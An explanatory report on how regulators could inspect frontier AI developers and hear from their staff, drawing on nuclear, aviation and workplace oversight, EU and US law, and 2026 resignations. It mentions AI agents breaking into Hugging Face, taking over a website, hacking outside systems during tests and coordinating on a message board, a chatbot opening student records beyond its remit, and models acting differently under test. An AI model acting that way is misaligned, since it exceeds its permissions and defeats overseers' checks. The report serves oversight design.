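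Anyone commissioning an audit should ask for the auditor's own incident record, including when it noticed each failure and when it told those affected. They should also pay for back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of the auditor's work. Suppose an auditor made 100 separate checks and got ten badly wrong. A second team that repeats 20 of the checks, chosen at random, has about a 90% chance of catching at least one error. If only one check was wrong, the chance falls to 20%, so the second team should also repeat every check on which the main conclusion depends.

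## Inspecting an organisation that knows it is being watched

METR's staff can work inside Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic lets them, whereas an inspector can enter an organisation without its permission. She can also demand evidence that it would rather keep to itself, and her agency can punish violations she finds. Each of these powers is weak without the others. If she can enter but can't demand records, she will see only what the organisation chooses to show her. If she can do both but nobody can impose a penalty, the organisation may wait out the inspection without changing anything.

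In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. They can get one by showing that they chose the workplace under a neutral plan, so American law can allow surprise inspections of companies that nobody suspects of breaking a rule.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began stationing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s. Most sites have at least two. These resident inspectors have an office at the plant but work for the NRC, and they can go almost anywhere without an escort. They read the control room's logs, attend the morning meeting, watch tests and look at equipment. The NRC limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to its staff.

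Under the system that the NRC introduced in 2000, oversight follows these steps:

1. The residents and visiting specialists carry out a planned programme of inspections. The company also reports figures every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.
2. When inspectors find that the company has fallen short, analysts estimate how much the failure added to the risk of an accident and give the finding a colour.
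3. If the colour is worse than green, the company can present its own evidence before the NRC makes the decision final.
4. The NRC publishes most findings, adds them up, and tightens its oversight as they accumulate.

| Colour of a reactor safety finding | Added chance of damage to the reactor core, per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
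| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

If everything is green, the company corrects its own faults and inspectors check a sample of the corrections. After a white finding, the NRC sends extra inspectors to see whether the company has understood the cause. A yellow finding, or several white ones in the same area, brings a larger team that also looks for the same cause elsewhere in the plant. After a red finding, inspectors examine the whole plant, including how its managers treat safety. At the last step, the NRC keeps the plant shut until it is satisfied.

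The company knows in advance roughly what each finding will lead to, which leaves less room for bargaining. An AI regulator couldn't copy the colours exactly, because nobody can calculate how much a faulty monitor adds to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. It could instead base them on how many safeguards failed and how many were left. A failure that left one working safeguard would then be more serious than one that left three, even if neither did any harm.

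### Peer review and insurance

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners of America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review one another. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some team members work at other companies' plants, so they know the job well. INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but the companies' chief executives see how their plants compare.

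A bad rating also costs money. The owners insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together. It requires INPO membership and uses the ratings when it sets premiums. The members would share the bill for a wrecked reactor, so they have good reason to want accurate ratings.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributed the scheme's success to the industry's belief that another accident anywhere could ruin every company. But INPO also needed the regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the company's directors, and its top executives soon left.

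AI developers depend on one another in a similar way, since a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on all. But they compete for the same customers and staff, while most electricity companies at the time had a region to themselves, so a developer would be much more reluctant to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks watching its researchers. Developers also have no shared insurer to give them a financial reason to accept such visits.

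### Davis-Besse

Neither the NRC nor INPO noticed one of the most dangerous faults at an American reactor since Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped sideways. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten a hole in the lid about the size of a football. The hole went through more than 15 cm of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about 1 cm thick to hold back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

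The corrosion had probably gone on for several years, and throughout that time the plant had a good reputation with both bodies and green ratings from the NRC. One of the NRC's indicators measured leaks, but this leak was too small to turn it from green. Boric acid and rust kept clogging the filters of a radiation monitor, until staff had to replace them every day or two instead of monthly. A photograph from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The plant's staff had come to accept the deposits, and NRC inspectors who knew of some of these signs did not follow them up.

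In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up at another plant, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to check their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a shutdown planned for the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that they had done so largely to spare the company the cost. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about earlier checks of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

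The NRC deserves some credit, because the check it had asked for led to the discovery. Davis-Besse was also only one of about 100 reactors. But the green ratings were almost no evidence about the lid, since nobody had cleaned it and looked at the bare metal. Having inspectors on site every day did not help, because they could see the lid only during a shutdown, and then they relied on the company to look.

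### Three studies of inspection

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries, which California's workplace safety agency had picked at random and inspected between 1996 and 2006, with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. The inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The study found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

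The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, visits each one without warning every 18 to 36 months, usually for about a week. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covers Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. It compares those admitted during a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it.

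Of the patients admitted in ordinary weeks, 7.21% died within 30 days, compared with 7.03% of those admitted during a visit. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points. That is 12 fewer deaths per 10,000 admissions during visits, with a 95% interval of 1 to 22. The gap was larger at major teaching hospitals. The researchers could not tell what staff did differently, and the complication rates they examined did not clearly change. Staff may have been more attentive while being watched.

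The third study tested whether inspecting more often reduces pollution. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Gujarat regulator from their earlier audit experiment. They randomly chose some of 960 factories to receive about twice as many inspections as the others. These factories complied with the rules only slightly more often, and their pollution barely changed.

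The difference between California and Gujarat was probably due to what happened after the inspector arrived. In California, she could order the employer to fix a hazard, such as a machine without a guard, and fine the employer even if nobody had been hurt yet. In Gujarat, where only extreme polluters faced serious penalties, a factory slightly over the limit could expect little more than a letter, however many times inspectors came.

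The extra visits in Gujarat were also poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it returned to those it suspected most. It visited half of all factories less than once a year, but might visit the dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. A regulator that suspects a particular AI developer should therefore send most of its inspectors there. It should still make some visits at random, because its suspicions may be wrong and companies it doesn't suspect would otherwise learn not to expect inspections.

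The hospital study compared the week of an inspector's visit with the weeks around it. Its results suggest that an inspector sees a slightly better hospital than patients usually get, even when the visit is unannounced. The comparison can't show whether accreditation makes hospitals safer over the years.

### What surprise is worth

Suppose engineers at an AI company switch off a monitor on 30% of days because it slows down their work. An inspector who comes unannounced on a random day has a 70% chance of finding it on. If she makes five such visits, spread out so that one day tells her little about the next, the chance that she catches the monitor off at least once is:

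1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

Nine visits would raise this to about 96%. If the engineers switch the monitor back on before every announced visit, she will never find it off, even after 100 such visits, and her reports will all be wrong in the same way.

Even a short warning can make inspections much less likely to catch a fault. If a receptionist keeps the inspector waiting and the engineers turn the monitor back on half the time, each visit's chance of catching the fault halves to 15%. The chance that at least one of five visits catches it falls from 83% to 56%. So the inspector should record how long it takes her to get from the front door to a screen.

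An inspector would need about 300 visits to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears on only 1% of days, which is an argument for having someone there all the time. Announced visits are still useful for finding faults that a company can't fix in a week, such as a shortage of trained staff. They also ensure that the people who can explain a complicated system are in the building.

Someone inspecting an AI company has an advantage over someone inspecting a factory. A factory inspector can't examine smoke that left the chimney last Tuesday, but an inspector at an AI company can use computer logs to check whether a monitor was running on every day of the year. If the company can't alter or delete those logs, one visit could find a fault that appeared on 1% of days. The inspector then mainly needs to keep secret which records she will ask for. A company that finds out a week ahead has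 time to prepare explanations and, if its logs are easy to edit, to alter them.

### Boeing and the delegated inspector

Regulators who lack staff or expertise often let the company do some of the inspecting. The FAA has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 people in the Boeing unit that did this work. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA had at first given Boeing responsibility for 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, and that by November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91.

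The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, which could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was too high. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far in one go, and important FAA officials did not understand the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

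*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the 2020 report of an investigation by a US House of Representatives committee, describes a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing paid and promoted these employees, who were approving its aircraft. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts.

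The FAA had delegated safety checks to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation doesn't always fail. Boeing's engineers knew things about the aircraft that few people at the FAA did. But the FAA had delegated so much that it had trouble noticing when a routine item became a dangerous one. An AI regulator that accepts a developer's own test results will have the same trouble unless it keeps enough staff to repeat some of the tests and chooses which ones without asking the developer.

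### The EU AI Office

Of the authorities described here, the European Commission's AI Office has the broadest powers over frontier developers. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

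Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can be given access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, up to everything the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. This stops the developer from learning which questions they asked and training its next model to answer them well. In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

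The developer still knows about an evaluation of this kind in advance. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which authorises these evaluations, requires the Office to consult a board of member states first and to give the developer its reasons and a deadline. The Office can use an evaluation to assess compliance only if it finds that the documents it has gathered are insufficient, but it can investigate a risk to the whole EU without that finding.

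The EU amended the AI Act in July to let the Office carry out on-site inspections, impose fines and accept binding commitments, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also covers remote inspections. But these powers come with the Office's new responsibility for AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. Article 92, which covers the models themselves, provides for technical access and does not mention entering a building. A developer could therefore dispute whether inspectors may enter the place where it trains and tests unreleased models. In competition cases, by contrast, the Commission can enter a company's premises without warning and seize documents, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains.

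The breach of Hugging Face became the first test of these powers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about it from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's requests to leading developers cover outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

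As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission is also looking into the incident in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. OpenAI sent it a report on the incident, according to *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

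More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the investigation still consisted only of letters, as far as the public knows. Letters can be effective if a false answer brings a fine, but they give the company time to word its answers carefully. By contrast, American accident investigators usually reach the site of a serious air crash within a day or two. The delay is poor evidence that the Office is reluctant to act, because it received its powers only after the breach and five months is not unusual for an EU case.

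The AI Act itself may be the bigger obstacle, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and lawyers told reporters that the incidents may therefore fall outside the Office's authority. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Office can inspect the product but not the research and testing in which its most dangerous failures have appeared so far.

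### American authorities

No federal agency in the United States has a clear legal right to inspect a frontier developer for safety. The closest existing power may be in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information and inspect premises in order to administer it. President Biden used the act in a 2023 order that made developers report their safety tests, but President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Using the act for surprise safety inspections would probably be challenged in court.

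The states have only some of an inspector's powers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess the risks of using their models internally, but it doesn't give the office a right to enter and check. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, and if the state's suit over the Hugging Face breach goes ahead, its lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath. Evidence obtained in these ways comes long after the event. New York's law creates an office to assess developers within its Department of Financial Services, which already sends examiners into banks and could use that experience.

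Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. So far California has done more to set up company disclosure than public checking, and the report recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI from hacking systems "in unintended ways". Fischer and Presta list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia among the signatories and say the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits.

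However, the accord created no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The chemical industry's early safety scheme also relied on members' promises without outside checks, and it did not speed up their cuts in pollution.

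Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that now wants developers to disclose incidents, could become an inspectorate, but Congress would have to give it lasting powers of entry and punishment. Policy can also change quickly without a law. In June, Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony for a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*).

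| Authority | Entry | Evidence it can demand | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | On-site for some AI systems; technical access to models | Documents, source code, model weights | Fines, or removal of the model from the market |
| California | No routine right | Summaries of risk assessments; documents and testimony in legal cases | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | By the company's consent | What the company agrees to share | None in law |

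### What a surprise visit would examine

An inspector with full powers should first make sure that nobody deletes anything. She could send a colleague to the cloud provider at the same time, because the company can't easily edit the provider's logs. Then she should ask for three kinds of evidence, choosing the dates and models herself.

| Evidence | What she does with it | What it could have revealed at OpenAI in summer 2026 |
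|---|---|---|
| Logs | Picks a few days and follows every serious alert to its end | The alert of 27 June, after which staff advised against stopping the run |
| Unreleased models | Compares the list of running models with the computers' own records, and checks which monitors cover each one | Hacking tests that ran without monitors reading the models' reasoning |
| Decision records | Reads the messages and drafts behind a decision to continue, restart or release | Who knew about the agents' message board when tests restarted on 7 July |

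Decision records are the hardest for invited inspectors to get, as METR found at OpenAI. Orrick notes that the Commission places great weight on draft documents in competition cases because it believes they can reveal what a company really intended. The final memo on a model's release will usually sound confident, but earlier drafts may show which doubts somebody removed.

Some organisations will have no incident records to inspect. The AI auditor Anna August describes a university chatbot that was meant only to answer general questions but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers saw this in the access logs and fixed it, but nobody officially recorded it. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), she writes that she asks every client for its records of anomalies and near misses, and that most have none. She wants independent audits to cover testing environments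 as well as released products. An inspector should treat missing records at a frontier developer as a finding, since the company has far more reason than a university to keep them.

### The case against inspection

The cost of inspecting AI developers would be fairly small. The owner of an American reactor pays the NRC more than $5 million a year in fees. Placing ten inspectors at each of six AI developers would cost $24 million a year, at $400,000 per inspector including support. The developers could pay this through a fixed levy, as reactor owners do. Delay would probably cost them much more. If inspectors can hold up a release for a month, a company will lose customers to competitors in countries without inspectors, and it will lobby hard against the system. The California study is only a little reassuring on this, because it concerned short visits to ordinary workplaces.

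Finding inspectors is harder than paying for them. The AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and adds that few independent experts are qualified to assess frontier models. Developers can offer such people several times a government salary. The NRC solved a similar problem by training its own inspectors, but reactors change slowly, and an AI inspector's training could be out of date within a year.

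A regulator can ease the shortage of machine learning experts by dividing the work. Generalist inspectors can ask who read last Thursday's alerts or notice that a monitor was off. A small group of specialists could concentrate on questions such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Companies also worry, reasonably, about protecting their secrets. An inspector with access to a model's weights is another person a thief could bribe or hack, and METR's security incidents show that outside assessors are targets. Inspectors could do most of their work on the company's computers and take away notes instead of copies. Governments may be harder to satisfy. The US may well object to foreign officials examining the weights of American models, particularly if it uses the same models for defence.

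Secrecy can also protect the inspectors from criticism. INPO keeps its ratings private so that nuclear plants will be candid, but this means the public can't compare the ratings with what happens later. A regulator should at least publish the date of each visit, the number and severity of its findings and whether the company has corrected them, since these details wouldn't help anyone steal from the company.

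The most serious objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The NRC gave too much weight to the company's costs at Davis-Besse, and Boeing employees did much of their regulator's work. AI developers have a lot of money and political influence. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, who signed the accord with Brockman's company. The donation doesn't show that OpenAI received any favours, but an inspectorate that answers directly to a president would always face suspicion of favouritism.

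A government could also misuse inspectors by sending them to companies that had criticised it or by leaking one developer's plans to another. Limits on how long an inspector stays at one company would help prevent capture by the company, but not this kind of misuse. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, a published rule for choosing whom to inspect, and a right to appeal to a court would protect both the public and the companies. The agency should also have its own inspector general, like the one who found out why the NRC had let Davis-Besse keep running.

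## Hearing from staff when official channels fail

Logs can show an inspector what people did, but rarely what they decided not to do. If a manager talks an engineer out of running a test, there may be no record of it, and only the two of them will know why. Staff also know which alerts everyone ignores and which checks they skip before a deadline.

Asking staff about danger is useful only if someone acts on their answers. A few months before the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the refinery's manager hired consultants from the Telos Group, who surveyed about 1,080 workers and interviewed 112. The consultants reported in January that they had never seen a site where the thought "I could die today" was so real to so many hourly workers. The workers knew about a danger that didn't show up in BP's injury rates, but the explosion still happened two months later.

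### Getting people to talk

Suppose ten people at an AI company know that managers ignored a serious safety finding, and each has a 5% chance of saying so publicly. The chance that all ten stay silent is about 60% (0.95^10), so public silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If each has a 50% chance of telling an assessor in a confidential interview, the chance that none of them does is about 0.1%. The real chance would be higher, because people with the same manager often have the same fears.

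Those fears can be reasonable. Staff may own shares that would lose value after a scandal, and only a handful of companies do the same work, so a reputation for disloyalty could end a career. An assessor should therefore choose interviewees from the full staff list, including people who work nights and people who recently changed teams. She should meet them without a manager or company lawyer present and keep their names out of her notes. In a team of four, even an anonymous quotation can identify someone, so she may have to look for a document that proves the same point.

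Surveys reach more people but give less detail. The assessor should compare teams, because a company's average can hide one department whose staff are frightened. She should also withhold results for very small groups. Exit interviews work best a few months after someone leaves, because people usually still want a good reference on their last day. The interviewer should come from outside the company.

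### Whether survey scores predict accidents

"Safety climate" is workers' shared sense of how much their managers care about safety. *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (Clarke, 2006) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about −0.22 between climate scores and accidents, so better scores went with slightly fewer accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found a stronger correlation, about −0.39, when scores were averaged across a work group.

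If these correlations held for whole companies and both measures followed a bell curve, a company with a below-average score would have a 57% to 63% chance of an above-average accident rate. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 to 1.7, so a poor score is a reason to look more closely at a programme, but not to condemn it.

Even this may overstate how well surveys predict accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate score better than the score predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt naturally rate their employer lower. Also, most of these studies counted ordinary injuries, which at Texas City were a poor guide to the danger of an explosion.

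The evidence from nuclear power is closer to what an AI regulator needs. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared safety culture survey results from 63 American nuclear sites with the sites' safety performance. Sites with better safety culture scores also performed better on several measures at the time, but the scores were less closely related to later performance. None of these studies covers AI developers. A company that pays managers for good scores will also probably get good scores whether or not anything improves.

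### How the NRC handles allegations

Workers at American nuclear plants can take a safety concern straight to the NRC, which calls it an allegation until someone has checked it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* describes the process:

1. A worker phones a hotline, sends an email or speaks to any NRC employee, who must pass the concern to an allegation coordinator.
2. A review board decides whether to inspect, open an investigation, ask the plant's owner to look into it, refer it to another agency or take no action.
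3. The NRC tries to finish simple cases within six months and tells the worker what it concluded.

The NRC shares the worker's name only with staff who need it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, even the inspectors who check the concern don't learn who raised it. But a court order or an urgent danger to the public may force the NRC to reveal the name.

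The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, many of which contained several concerns. According to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*, over the previous five years it substantiated an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear material, such as fuel factories and hospitals. The other reactor concerns weren't necessarily false. For example, one anonymous complaint about the Quad Cities plant in Illinois was too vague to check. The NRC still learns a lot from the reactor concerns it confirms, because its inspectors might never have found some of those problems themselves.

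Employers must not punish workers for raising concerns internally or with the NRC. The rule for new reactors, in the eCFR's *Employee protection*, also covers contractors' employees. It bans any term in an employment agreement or settlement that would discourage someone from going to the NRC. The NRC can fine a retaliating employer or suspend its licence, but only the Department of Labor can order the employer to reinstate or compensate the worker, who has 180 days to file a complaint with the department.

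Retaliation is much harder to prove than a faulty valve. The NRC has to reveal the worker's name to investigate, so it normally won't take the case if the worker wants to stay anonymous. By the end of April 2025, it had substantiated none of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. In 83% of the closed cases that had met the initial test for retaliation, the worker had withdrawn the complaint.

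Others choose mediation. If the worker and employer settle, the NRC generally drops its own investigation of the retaliation. The worker may get compensation quickly, but her colleagues may never learn whether a manager broke the rules.

*NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that new retaliation investigations at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rose from 11 in the 2021 financial year to 23 in 2025. The NRC's latest annual report on investigations says that 100% closed within a year but, unlike earlier reports, leaves out how many confirmed any wrongdoing. Outsiders need that missing figure most, and a regulator's programme can look good on speed without it.

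### Two plants with a sudden rise in allegations

An unusual number of allegations from one plant can mean that its staff no longer trust their managers. In 2024, the median operating reactor site had three allegations. St Lucie in Florida had 21, up from four the year before, and Quad Cities had 11, up from three. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked more closely at both sites.

At St Lucie, inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that these staff felt free to raise concerns. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations, the department that runs the reactors, and found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their superiors. An assessor who had spoken only to the first 12 would have missed the problem in operations.

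The NRC did not substantiate any of the six concerns about retaliation at St Lucie from that year. Staff can be afraid to speak up even when investigators can't prove retaliation, so an assessor shouldn't treat a lack of proven cases as a sign of openness.

At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and found the climate adequate. The number of allegations had pointed to a real problem at the other plant but apparently not at Quad Cities, so it is more useful for deciding where to hold interviews than for reaching a verdict.

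Allegations from St Lucie fell to three in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. Fewer allegations could mean that managers had improved or that staff had given up on reporting. Better evidence of improvement came in March 2025, when inspectors went back, interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new problems.

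### Protections for AI staff

California's SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give whoever made the report monthly updates on the company's response, and brief their directors every quarter.

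But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that someone has switched off a monitor may not be covered, and the contractors who tested Anthropic's models for eleven months with the filters off would not be. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but only if they report something they reasonably believe is illegal. Much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

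The EU AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of breaches of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report such breaches. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but would probably find it hard to use European law against an American employer who fired her for it.

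Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report dangers to public safety as well as violations of law, let them seek reinstatement and double back pay, and stop employers from making them sign away these rights. The bill went to a Senate committee and has no effect unless Congress passes it.

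Companies' contracts have sometimes discouraged people from speaking. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report and said it had never taken anyone's shares. That summer, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it was removing them.

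Contracts are only one reason people keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI after refusing to sign its agreement, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. An assessor could test his claim by asking for a list of papers the company delayed or refused to publish, then asking the researchers why each was held back.

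### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a public statement, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate against the commercial pressure it faced, but did not call it fake.

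Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He said this while still in the job, which is a modest sign that Anthropic's staff can say unwelcome things in public. But his reply is about how hard the problem is, so it doesn't show whether the company finds most of its present failures or very few of them.

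Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Hubinger's reply. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues as terrified of the systems they are building. Benton thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He does not describe any particular failure that the company hid, but his new employer, METR, can now ask him where to look.

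David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*), so he should know what the company left out of them. He resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He also told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

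Robinson mainly argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as its models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes this passage and OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. The reply is too general to be very convincing. OpenAI could have given a better answer by citing its recent delay of a model's release over safety concerns, which KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports. Even so, Robinson could be right about the culture, because a company may take more care for a while after a very public failure.

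OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between these dismissals and Robinson's departure. Companies have to be able to punish leaks, and the nuclear rules allow employers to discipline a whistleblower for legitimate, unrelated reasons. An outsider can't tell from the news whether the dismissals were fair, but she can ask the researchers' former colleagues whether they have since become more reluctant to raise concerns.

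On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter urging staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that their work wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He accepted that staff have real reasons to stay, above all access to information the public doesn't have. He also runs a nonprofit that wants to hire such staff.

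If many staff took his advice, outsiders might hear a lot of frank testimony at first and then very little, because the people most likely to notice and report the next failure would have left. An assessor who wants to hear about later failures might prefer some of them to stay, provided they have somewhere safe to report.

### How much weight testimony deserves

A large company will lose some unhappy employees every year, even if its safety programme is good. Suppose the chance that at least one employee leaves and publicly criticises the company in a given year is 60% if the programme works and 80% if it is only for show. One such departure would then raise a regulator's belief that the programme is for show from 50% to only about 57%. Several departures in one autumn may not add much more evidence, because they influence one another. Benton wrote when he did because of Coxon's resignation,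 and Bengio quoted Coxon in his letter.

A specific, checkable claim is worth much more. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. Tech Brew summarises a *New Yorker* report that the team received only about 1% to 2%. An auditor could settle this from the company's computing records. If a gap that large occurred at 5% of companies with effective programmes and 40% of those with programmes only for show, the likelihood ratio would be 8, and confirming the gap would raise a regulator's belief that the programme was for show from 50% to 89%.

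A former employee may be angry, have a book to sell or work for a competitor, but these motives matter less once a claim has been checked against evidence such as computing records. If nobody can check the claim, the assessor should ask whether the person saw the event or heard about it, whether others independently describe it, and what the person gains or loses by speaking. Testimony can be especially credible when it might reduce the value of shares the person still owns in the company.

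### Questions for staff

| Question | A convincing answer | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| When did a safety finding last delay a release, and for how long? | A date, a model and the finding | Release schedules and messages from that week |
| Who can stop a release, or an agent that is running tonight? | Different people name the same person, who has done it before | A timed drill |
| What was the last problem you reported, and what happened next? | Someone replied, and the problem stopped | The incident file and a repeat of the failure |
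| Which alerts does your team usually ignore? | A particular type of alert, with a reason | Alert logs |
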